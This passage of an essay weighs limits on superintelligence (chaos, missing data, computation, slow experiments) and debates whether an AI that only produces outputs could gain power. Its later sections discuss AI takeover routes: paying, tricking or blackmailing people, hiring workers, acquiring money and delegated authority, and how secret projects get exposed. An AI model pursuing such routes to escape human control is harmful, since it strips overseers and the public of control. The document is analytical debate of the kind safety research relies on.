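Managing a business means using these skills together for weeks, while customers and suppliers look after their own interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an early attempt in *Project Vend* (2025). One of its models ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

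In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did better. They had proper records of stock and customers, and had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but its AI manager was still too accommodating and missed legal problems. It was ready to agree a price for a future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

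The shop exposed a weakness that the persuasion experiments could not. In those experiments, the AI only had to argue for one side for 15 minutes. The AI running the shop also had to refuse people, and a system that can persuade others may not be able to resist persuasion itself.

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025, tests whether an AI can finish freelance jobs to a client's satisfaction. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The best AI system produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Many of the failures were basic, such as missing parts, damaged files or amateurish work. AI has improved so much since then that we can't infer from this figure or the shop's losses how well the systems of late 2026 would do. The index doesn't test management,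 since none of the projects required the AI to hire, motivate or dismiss anyone.

### A machine that treats people as scenery

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, worry that developers will build a machine that is extremely good at isolated tasks but bad at living among others. They call it solipsistic, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. Its developers would have trained it as though the world did not respond to its actions, conditions would be the same after its release as before, and other people were patterns to predict rather than agents with their own plans.

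The usual mathematics of learning by trial and error uses a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a), that situation s will turn into situation s′ if the system takes action a. But once other people notice the system's strategy and adjust to it, the probability depends on the strategy too. Suppose that a bargaining program has learned from old records that 60 per cent of landowners accept a low offer if it comes with a deadline. A developer uses the program across a county, the landowners tell each other about their offers, and soon only 20 per cent accept. The program's estimate was right for the old records but is now three times too high. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of strategy self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the faster other people change their behaviour.

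Trivedi and colleagues also imagine three AI booking systems in San Francisco in 2027. Each makes phantom reservations to secure tables for its own users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Restaurants that are officially full end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done its job perfectly. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones like this.

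Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how everyone would respond. They argue that a new technology creates situations for which there are no past data, that people may change their behaviour because they know a system is predicting it, and that there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. They add that even a perfect prediction would not be enough, because people in an open society expect to have a say in decisions that affect them.

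These are good reasons to think that no machine could predict everyone's responses perfectly, but human negotiators can't either. They notice when a tactic stops working and try another, and a machine that kept learning could do the same. The booking example is also not really about a lack of social skill, since socially skilled people still overfish the sea. The argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how developers train and test AI than as a prediction about every possible superintelligence.

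Genewein and colleagues reply to it briefly. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind is an author of both papers. They point out that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including changing ones and ones that require cooperation, so in principle a machine that maximised its score would not be solipsistic. They concede that avoiding a solipsistic superintelligence is an important problem in practice, and that solving it will probably take more than today's tests, which are mostly static tasks. Their argument from principle also applies only to a perfect score. Because of how the measure weights environments, a machine that dealt very badly with landowners could still get a nearly perfect score.

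The results so far fit the worry about static tests fairly well. AI has surpassed human experts at short, typed persuasion of strangers, who had little chance to learn how to resist it. It has matched them at short-range forecasting, where a bot's tournament forecast doesn't affect outcomes such as the price of oil. It did worst in the shop, where customers could learn what worked on it, though the models there were also older. Nobody has yet measured how well the best systems of late 2026 bargain for high stakes, lead a team of people for a year, or persuade someone to do something they would later regret.

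## Where more thinking stops helping

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion, a machine could reason far better than any person and still be hardly any better at either task. The same could happen wherever something other than reasoning limits performance. The main candidates are chaos, missing data, problems too large to compute, and experiments that take years. In each case, how far a machine could surpass people depends on how close they already are to the limit.

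### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every object and all the forces acting on it. Such an intelligence would see the future as clearly as the past. Chaos is one reason no real machine could do this. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different outcomes. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that because nobody can measure anything with perfect precision, chaos limits how accurate some predictions can be, however intelligent the predictor is.

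Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day:

error after n days = starting error × 2ⁿ

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an instrument that makes the starting error a thousand times smaller gives the forecaster about ten days before the error grows back to its old size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A millionfold improvement gives about twenty days, and a billionfold improvement about thirty. Better reasoning can correct mistakes in the forecaster's theory, but it can't supply digits the instrument never recorded.

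In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how soon prediction fails in a simplified game, where a ball bounces without friction among three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart. Because the discs are curved, the gap between two slightly different paths grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. A player who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre would be unable to predict its path after about three bounces. Knowing the position a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

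The weather may be harder to predict than the doubling rule suggests, because very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Each improvement in measurement would then add less forecast time than the one before. If the first added eight days, the next four, the next two and so on, the total would never exceed 16 days, however good the instruments became. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual estimate of a two-week limit to a study from 1966. They also cite a 2019 estimate that reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

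Vonich and Hakim doubt the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts fitted the actual weather. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. So there are starting conditions from which the model can forecast about a month ahead. But this method works only once the outcome is known, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such conditions in time to use them. Some of the adjustments probably made up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements, since the same adjusted conditions reduced another AI model's error by at most 21 per cent.

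Estimates of how much data a good forecast needs can be badly wrong, though. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. They think the models succeed because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. The models learn how those motions affect the large-scale weather without inheriting their fast-growing errors. The version of the Pangu-Weather model that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps stays useful for only 2 days. The weather is still chaotic, but a superintelligence might find other shortcuts that people have missed.

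AI Impacts points out that the statistics of chaotic motion may be predictable even when the motion itself isn't. Nobody can say in March whether it will rain on the day in May when the contractors pour the factory's floor, but records show how often it rains in May, so a manager can allow spare days or put up a tent. Good pinball players also plan around what they can't predict. According to Heninger, they catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

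A reply to such arguments, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that people can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum normally swings unpredictably, but fast vibration can hold it upright. The reply also objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who can't predict chaotic systems either but still make plans that work. Chaos would keep a machine from planning much better than people only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world, and nobody has shown that they have.

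It is also unclear how far chaos makes human behaviour unpredictable. Even if the effect is large, a negotiator doesn't have to predict a whole conversation with the landowner. She can listen to each answer before deciding what to say next, and a machine could do the same.

### Missing data

Suppose that the company surveys 1,000 residents about its factory. Seventy per cent of them answer, and 60 per cent of those are in favour, which makes 420 known supporters. The other 300 residents might all be against the factory or all be for it:

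lowest possible support: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

highest possible support: (0.7 × 0.6) + 0.3 = 0.72

True support therefore lies between 42 and 72 per cent. The company can't tell whether it has majority support, and no calculation with these answers alone will settle it. The width of the range equals the share of people who didn't answer. If the company surveyed 10,000 residents and 30 per cent again didn't answer, the range would be just as wide.

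In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski use this kind of reasoning to question whether AI is on course to surpass people at predicting from incomplete data. Their most extreme example is a May 2024 election poll in which 54.4 per cent of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4 per cent. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

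Pollsters usually get a single number by assuming that people who don't respond resemble similar people who do. That would put support for the factory at exactly 60 per cent, but residents who ignore surveys may have different views from those who fill them in. A weaker assumption is that support among residents who didn't respond is within 10 percentage points of support among those who did. Total support would then lie between 57 and 63 per cent, and the company could count on a majority. Whether that assumption is believable depends on the town. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

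Questions about cause and effect always involve missing data, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the landowner sells after a higher offer, the company will never find out whether she would have accepted the lower one. Researchers get round this by randomly assigning people to groups and comparing the groups, but the company has only one landowner. Even in a randomised trial, some people drop out or don't follow their assigned treatment.

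Dominitz and Manski conclude that machines of the current type will not do better than people at finding credible assumptions. Machine-learning researchers generally fill in missing values as though they were missing at random, and Dominitz and Manski found no published work in the field that used weaker assumptions and reported a range. They don't dismiss the possibility that some future AI will find a better way to make decisions under uncertainty.

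Their arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove their forecast about machines. An assumption is credible when someone has good reasons for it, and a machine that had read every survey of every similar town might have better reasons than a pollster. It could also collect the missing facts, perhaps by telephoning all 300 silent residents at the same time. Sometimes the exact number isn't needed either. If the council would approve any factory with at least 40 per cent support, even the widest range is enough to decide.

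### Problems too large to compute

Some limits would hold even for a machine that had every relevant fact. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a few from physics. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information always takes some energy. These limits would hardly affect the factory, since light could travel halfway round the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second.

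A builder would more often run into the limits studied in complexity theory, which deals with how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose the contractors have 20 jobs to do and want the quickest order. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years. With 25 jobs it would need nearly 500 million years, and a computer a thousand times faster would still need nearly 500,000 years.

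Because of this sort of combinatorial explosion, no physical computer could evaluate every possible outcome of a realistic decision, as Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. But planners seldom need to. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often describe only the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing. A site manager can start with a sensible order and keep swapping jobs as long as each swap saves time. The resulting schedule may be a day longer than the best one, which will rarely matter.

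Some of the limits are also conjectures. Mathematicians have not proved that the hardest scheduling problems need so much work, although most believe it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. If one holds up, the puzzles may still be hard, but less hard than experts assumed.

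Limits from logic are firmer. Ganguly (2025) pairs the limits of prediction with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Turing similarly showed that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that consulted it about itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker would be wrong. But the factory's engineers only have to check the program that controls their presses, and they can keep that program simple.

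Genewein and colleagues concede that limits of this kind only rule out perfection, and that we can rarely use them to work out whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as simulating a whole human brain.

### Waiting for experiments

Genewein and colleagues also list time as a limit. If a computer can't simulate something precisely enough, as with many living organisms and whole economies, somebody has to try it out and wait for the result. Luuk (2026) bases a much larger argument on this need to experiment in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk works in research at Pfizer, and the clearest example comes from the drug industry. There may be around 10³³ drug-like molecules. Even after someone guesses the right one, chemists need days or weeks to make it, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical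 trials take years.

Suppose people take ten years to develop a new drug, with two spent thinking and eight waiting for results. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. It could save more time by choosing better experiments and avoiding some failures.

Luuk's historical example is Archimedes, who calculated pi with remarkable accuracy and worked out the law of the lever in the third century BC. Luuk thinks his abilities were comparable to Einstein's. Archimedes didn't discover relativity because he lacked knowledge that people gained later, including algebraic notation, calculus, a long series of planetary observations, and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that was supposed to carry light. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence would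 also start with the knowledge of its own time and would have to wait for experiments to add to it.

Archimedes lacked two kinds of knowledge. He could not have deduced the result of an experiment that nobody had done. But notation and calculus are inventions, and a person in Syracuse could have come up with them given enough time. Luuk also asks why Archimedes didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires no observations. Archimedes had one lifetime, and mathematicians took many generations to develop what the proof needed. A million copies of a fast program might need far less time. They would also start with today's libraries, so the only observations they lacked would be those that nobody had made or recorded.

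### Luuk's model

To estimate how much intelligence would speed up discovery, Luuk simulated a searcher that tests hypotheses one at a time. It repeats four steps:

1. The searcher lists the hypotheses it can test now. Some become testable only after others have succeeded.
2. It picks one. With a certain probability, which represents its intelligence, it picks the most useful hypothesis on the list. Otherwise it picks at random.
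3. It tests the hypothesis. The test takes the same time however intelligent the searcher is, and whether or not the hypothesis succeeds.
4. If the hypothesis succeeds, the searcher adds it to what it knows, which may make others testable.

A searcher with intelligence b therefore has a chance of b + (1 − b)r of picking a useful hypothesis, where r is the share of useful ones on the list. To compare two searchers, Luuk divides one chance by the other:

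M = [b1 + (1 − b1)r] / [b2 + (1 − b2)r]

- M is the speed-up, or how many times faster the more intelligent searcher finds its next useful hypothesis.
- b1 is the intelligence of the better searcher, from 0 (always guesses) to 1 (always chooses the best).
- b2 is the intelligence of the other searcher, on the same scale.
- r is the share of hypotheses on the list that are useful.

Luuk uses 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary searcher. If 5 per cent of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence is about six times as fast:

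M = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.905 / 0.145 ≈ 6.2

If half of them are useful, its lead almost disappears, because even a guesser will often be right:

M = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.7

As useful hypotheses become rarer, M gets closer to 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

Luuk ran the simulation 100 times in each of six settings to compare the searchers. Some settings included mandatory approvals, which delayed tests at ten important points, much as the council's permit would delay the factory. The table gives the average time each searcher took to make all the progress it could.

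| Setting | Ordinary searcher (0.1) | Superintelligence (0.9) | Ideal searcher (1.0) | Speed-up from ordinary to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
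| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups range from 1.8 to 8.9. Although only about 5 per cent of the hypotheses were useful, the speed-ups in the digital and physical settings are higher than the 6.2 calculated above, because the mix of hypotheses on the list changes as the search goes on. Approvals slowed the superintelligence much more than the ordinary searcher. In the digital setting, the superintelligence took 4.9 times as long with approvals, compared with 1.6 times for the ordinary searcher, which already spent most of its time on bad ideas.

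Even the ideal searcher took 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a superintelligence to transform technology within days or weeks. Intelligence gives a big speed-up only where most ideas fail, but finding out which ones fail takes a long time in the physical world, so a machine could be nine times as fast as people and still be slow.

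The point about slow tests is sound, but the simulation adds less support than it appears to. Luuk set each test to take 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one, and a successful search needs roughly ten tests in either. The ideal searcher's 902 units are essentially nine tests at 100 units each.

The ceiling of nine also comes from the scale Luuk chose. The maximum score is 1 and the ordinary searcher scores 0.1, so even a perfect mind could be only ten times as fast. In another comparison, Luuk gave the weaker searcher a score of 0.009, and the superintelligence was up to 55 times as fast. The simulation doesn't show which of these scores best describes a human scientist, so we can't use it to estimate how far a machine could get ahead of one.

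A cleverer scientist might also shorten the tests. Suppose that developing a better instrument takes 300 units and cuts each later test from 100 units to 10. Nine tests would then take 390 units instead of 900. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this possibility out, but replies that a new instrument needs testing too. That testing would delay the gain but not cancel it. Running several tests at once could also save time, though not, as Luuk points out, when each test depends on the previous result.

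Luuk also admits that the model omits the reuse of earlier results and discovery by reasoning alone. In the simulation, a success makes new hypotheses testable but doesn't make the searcher better at choosing among them. Real discoveries often improve that choice. For example, the periodic table let chemists predict the properties of undiscovered elements, so they no longer had to search blindly.

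### How much can a mind infer?

Bostrom had already answered the claim that a superintelligence would have to wait for evidence. Luuk reports Bostrom's argument that it might infer a great deal from very little evidence, or even none, so keeping information from it would not reliably limit its power. Luuk replies that such inferences become knowledge only when someone confirms them. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

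In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet ought to be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place on the first night they looked. He later used the same kind of reasoning to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, and predicted a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. Only observation could show which prediction was right, but reasoning had reduced the search for Neptune from the whole sky to one night's work. A superintelligence might similarly reduce the work needed for many experiments. Like people, it might also sometimes act on a well-supported belief without waiting for confirmation.

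Faster thinking can lead directly to faster progress in fields like mathematics, where nobody has to wait for a physical experiment. Luuk accepts this exception, though he points out that searching for a proof still takes time. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Software is similar, because a programmer can often test an idea in seconds. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs.

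### People face the same limits

All these limits apply to people too, who can't predict a pinball's path for 12 bounces, tell what 300 silent residents are thinking or speed up a five-year clinical trial. A limit therefore helps people keep up with a machine only where people are already close to that limit, as they are at noughts and crosses.

Weather forecasters may already be fairly close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If good forecasts now last nine or ten days and the limit is about two weeks, the best possible forecaster would be ahead by less than a week. Some political forecasts may also be close to their limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. In mathematics, nobody knows of a limit just above the best humans. Physical research is somewhere in between, but Luuk's figures still leave room for a large lead, such as a company doing in one year what takes its competitors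 nine.

The limits also give little support to the idea that a superintelligence would only calculate. They restrict calculation itself, which people expect such a machine to be good at, and give no reason to think it would be worse than a person at bargaining or managing. On the building site, neither the machine nor the contractors could know in March that it would rain on the day chosen for the concrete. When the rain came, the machine could rearrange the remaining jobs in seconds, while a human manager might need the rest of the afternoon.

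## The claim that a mind which only calculates is powerless

A new schedule doesn't help a rained-off building site until the contractors follow it. The same goes for every drawing and forecast that a computer produces, which suggests a simple argument that a superintelligence would have no effect on the world by itself. In its strongest form, the argument lets the machine be as clever as anyone likes:

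1. A system that only calculates produces nothing but outputs, such as text, numbers and drawings.
2. Changing the world takes hands, money or authority.
3. Outputs cannot secure any of these.
4. So a system that only calculates is powerless.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of things that nobody would call powerless. A robot's controller only sends numbers to motors, and a human brain only sends signals along nerves. The second premise is roughly right too, provided that "hands" includes machines and other people's hands. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that a machine couldn't use its outputs to get hands, money or authority. (Whether it would have any reason to try is a separate question.)

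### Hawking's cat

The best-known illustration of this claim is in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, published on Idle Words. He imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed and spoke through a computer, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was much cleverer than the cat, but even if he had spent his career studying feline behaviour, he couldn't have talked it into the carrier if it refused to go in. Cegłowski expects some people to call the example offensive or unfair because Hawking was disabled. He replies that an AI would start out in a similar position, since it would sit on a server and have to talk to people to achieve its goals.

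Cegłowski then gives two harder cases. Einstein, whom he describes as muscular, could have picked the cat up, but he would have been using his arms rather than his intelligence, and the cat might still have put up a good fight. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against its emus, but the birds scattered and the soldiers failed. So even a machine with a body, or a well-armed group of such machines, might be unable to control less intelligent creatures.

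According to MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), an AI with an uncooperative cat could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, as anyone else can. Hawking's nurses could have caught the cat for him. Although he could produce words only very slowly, he held a chair at Cambridge and wrote a book that sold millions of copies.

The flaw in the example is easier to see if we distinguish "power over" from "power to", terms that Bales also uses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things. Power to do something is the ability to bring about a result, by whatever route. Alone with the cat, Hawking has neither power over it nor the power to get it into the carrier. If a nurse is in the next room, he can get the cat into the carrier by asking the nurse to do it, though he still has no power over the cat. The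 example therefore shows that intelligence gives little power over a creature that doesn't understand words. It would show that intelligence gives no power at all only if Hawking couldn't reach anyone who understands them.

People are much easier to influence with words than cats are. MIRI points out that we are more social and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a speaker can persuade or hire us without any physical threat. For example, a speaker who can't persuade a cat to get into a carrier could find plenty of people willing to put it there for £20.

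Cegłowski also argues that a machine far more intelligent than us might not be able to think like a human, just as we can't think like a cat. A machine that couldn't understand people would be bad at hiring them to help it. But we find cats hard to understand partly because they can't write down what they want. Today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they have already been more persuasive than professional canvassers in typed conversations. Cegłowski's worry is more plausible for a machine built in a completely different way.

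The emus won one campaign, in which people used one method. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, and gives the example of rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. Most pet cats also live where people choose and eat what people give them, even if they sometimes avoid being put in a carrier. Human control over other species is far from complete, since every large city still has rats, but it has grown as people have learned more.

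### People and machines the AI does not command

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a similar objection without referring to animals. He argues that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start out with none of them. He noted that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, so an AI would need people even to keep its own computers running. Robots have improved since Lee wrote this, but the ones used in strangers' homes in 2026 failed at nearly half their chores, so his point still holds.

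But a mind that needs people can still be powerful. A chief executive can't repair the power lines either, and her company would stop within hours if nobody else did. She is powerful because electricians come when someone calls them. Whether an AI could be powerful in the same way depends on whether it could also get people to do the work it needs.

In *The Power of Intelligence*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky replies that the first humans had no tools, guns or money either. He complains that people ask where an AI would get money as though our ancestors had found money rather than invented it. Bees won't sell honey for an electronic transfer, he writes, because money exists only for the species that invented it and still believes in it.

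Lee's reply to a reader of Understanding AI also answers Yudkowsky. The reader had compared the arrival of a superintelligence to that of Europeans in North America. Lee objected that the Europeans were no cleverer than the people they met, but had brought muskets, cannons and diseases. Without their weapons and tools, Lee argued, they would have needed decades to make guns or other metal tools from scratch.

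Yudkowsky and Lee could both be right about history, and a machine that had to start from nothing would be slow enough to give us plenty of warning. But a machine built now could buy steel from existing steelworks, which sell to anyone who pays, so it would need the right to buy steel more than it would need to know how to make it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could easily get people to help it. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they say it could pay, trick or blackmail people, or simply ask its users, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI with internet access could also do anything a remote worker can do. They mention a language model that led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less, so many users protested that some of the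 company's researchers were surprised, even though the model hadn't been trying to recruit supporters.

These cases show that people act on what a computer tells them, but they don't show that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing. Going to a parade takes only an evening, and nobody chose who went. Crime bosses usually earned their followers' loyalty or fear before going to prison, and an AI would have no such history. In another discussion on Understanding AI, Lee points out that an AI would start with no friends and couldn't meet anyone face to face, and that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the person in front of them. He adds that much of what an AI would need to know is scattered among employees, some of whom couldn't put it into words, and that a company would notice if a stranger kept asking its staff oddly specific questions.

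Lee also considers an AI that had overcome all this. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had suggested that AI systems might develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Replying to a reader of Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers online. Lee argues that it would need a permit for any large factory, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years and would attract attention. Many small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy weapons that a world war requires.

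A short calculation shows why the size of a secret project matters so much. Suppose that each worker has a one in 200 chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

chance that nobody reports it = 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of workers

The project has a 95 per cent chance of staying secret with ten workers, but less than a 1 per cent chance with 1,000. The true figures could be much higher or lower, because workers who each see only a small part of a project may suspect nothing, while one suspicious worker may alert the rest.

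Lee's argument is strong against the idea that a machine could secretly raise an army, but it does little to support the claim that outputs are powerless. An AI with a trillion dollars and a million workers would already be richer than almost any company. If its factory made water pumps, no one would have anything to report. Lee also concedes that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

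Lee's own favourite example also complicates the claim that a mind which only calculates is powerless. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* describes the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. Thousands of people worked there, though films show Alan Turing and a handful of mathematicians doing nearly everything. Hundreds of people built the codebreaking machines, called bombes, and hundreds of women operated them. Lee concludes that people overrate the lone genius.

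In reply to a similar point from Cegłowski, MIRI says that one rack of computers could hold several villages of Einsteins, all working together. They could replace the mathematicians but not the women who operated the bombes. Turing didn't operate most of the bombes himself. His designs, techniques and explanations were all outputs, and they helped to win a war because a government put thousands of people to work on them. A large organisation can also keep a secret if it has enough authority over its members. These people kept theirs for about thirty years, far longer than the calculation would suggest, because they believed in the cause and the law forbade them to talk.

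### Money

Money is the easiest of the three to move with outputs, because an electronic payment is just a message between computers. Programs have traded shares for years. But a program can't normally open a bank account in its own name, so in practice an AI can spend money only if someone lets it spend theirs.

Companies have started to let AI agents make purchases. BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026* reports that Visa had completed hundreds of real purchases that AI agents began, on live systems and within preset controls. In February 2026, Mastercard completed New Zealand's first fully authenticated purchases by AI agents, according to Westpac (2026). Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* describes a live purchase through an agent, made with the payments company Worldline and the bank ING, in which every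 stage of the payment took place in Europe. These are mostly the companies' own accounts of early tests, and they don't show how often customers use such agents.

In the model that Visa describes in PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*, an AI agent searches, decides and pays on behalf of a person or a business, using a live card wherever merchants already accept cards. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says that AI agents have created a steady demand to pay for resources at machine speed, and that newer blockchains have made payments of one cent to one dollar practical for the first time.

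For now, customers keep much of the control. Visa's system lets them set spending limits and decide where, when and how an agent can spend, according to American Banker's *How agentic commerce redefines AI's role in payments*. Some services have been more cautious. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout let people buy directly from American sellers but asked them to tap "Buy" first, according to FXC Intelligence. Nobody has settled who is responsible if an agent buys the wrong thing, or if someone tricks it into spending money elsewhere. Visa calls trust the hardest part of the problem, because ordinary commerce assumes the buyer is a person with judgement who can answer for a mistake.

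An agent with a £50 limit on its payment card could pay someone to put a cat into a carrier, but it couldn't buy a factory site. Its owner could also cancel the card at any moment. The agent therefore has only a little power, but that is more than the third premise allows.

An AI could also earn money for its owner. A reader of Understanding AI points out that he could do many remote jobs without meeting his employer, then use his wages to hire people in cities he will never visit. To do the same, an AI would have to be good enough at the jobs, and the best systems of October 2025 could complete very few freelance projects to a client's satisfaction. Anthropic's first AI shopkeeper lost money, and a system that can't manage money gains little lasting power from having access to it.

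### Authority and trust

Authority seems harder to acquire than money. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He thinks power in the real world depends more on having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him authority, not because his brain by itself is the best in the world at achieving goals.

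Patel's account of rulers is convincing, but it undermines the claim that something that only produces outputs has no power. A president governs by speaking and signing things, a general gives orders, and a judge reads out a sentence that other people carry out. All three have power though they produce only words, and a president's words have more effect than an ordinary person's because more people act on them. Patel's argument shows that being clever doesn't automatically bring authority to machines or to physicists, but not that a machine could never have any.

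The simplest way for a machine to get authority is for someone to delegate it. Software already directs many people's work. As one reader of Understanding AI observes, Amazon warehouse workers mostly take items off shelves and pack them following a computer's instructions, and millions of drivers follow the route Google Maps gives them. The warehouse workers obey because their employer has told them to, and the drivers because the route is usually good. Neither group has to think the software is legitimate in the way a government is. On the factory site, the owner could tell the contractors to follow the AI's schedule. The AI would then have a foreman's authority until she changed her mind.

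Money can also buy the use of someone else's authority, or of the trust other people place in them. An AI has no friends in the town, as Lee says, but it could pay the estate agent whom the landowner has known for twenty years. It could also pay for an inspection by an engineer, whose signature on a safety certificate counts because the engineer is qualified. But paying a councillor for a vote is a crime, and an honest engineer won't sign a certificate for an unsafe roof.

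A machine could also have influence through a person in authority who takes its advice. Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII of France, relied on a friar called Father Joseph, who held no great office but helped to shape French foreign policy. Only elected councillors can vote on the factory's permit, but if most of them ask the same AI for advice and usually follow it, the AI has a good deal of influence over the vote. Like Father Joseph, it would lose that influence if people stopped taking its advice.

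Lee thinks people can take an AI's advice and still make the important decisions. In his essay on Hollywood plots, he distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. A self-driving Waymo car steers without anyone approving each turn, and sometimes crosses a double yellow line to get around a parked vehicle, but the passenger chooses the destination and the company sets the fare. Lee was answering the writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued in 2016 that AI systems that act directly will outcompete those that rely on a person to carry out their advice. Lee also responds to the objection that people may not understand a superintelligence's advice. He says real geniuses can often explain themselves, as Turing did when he convinced his superiors that the bombe was worth building.

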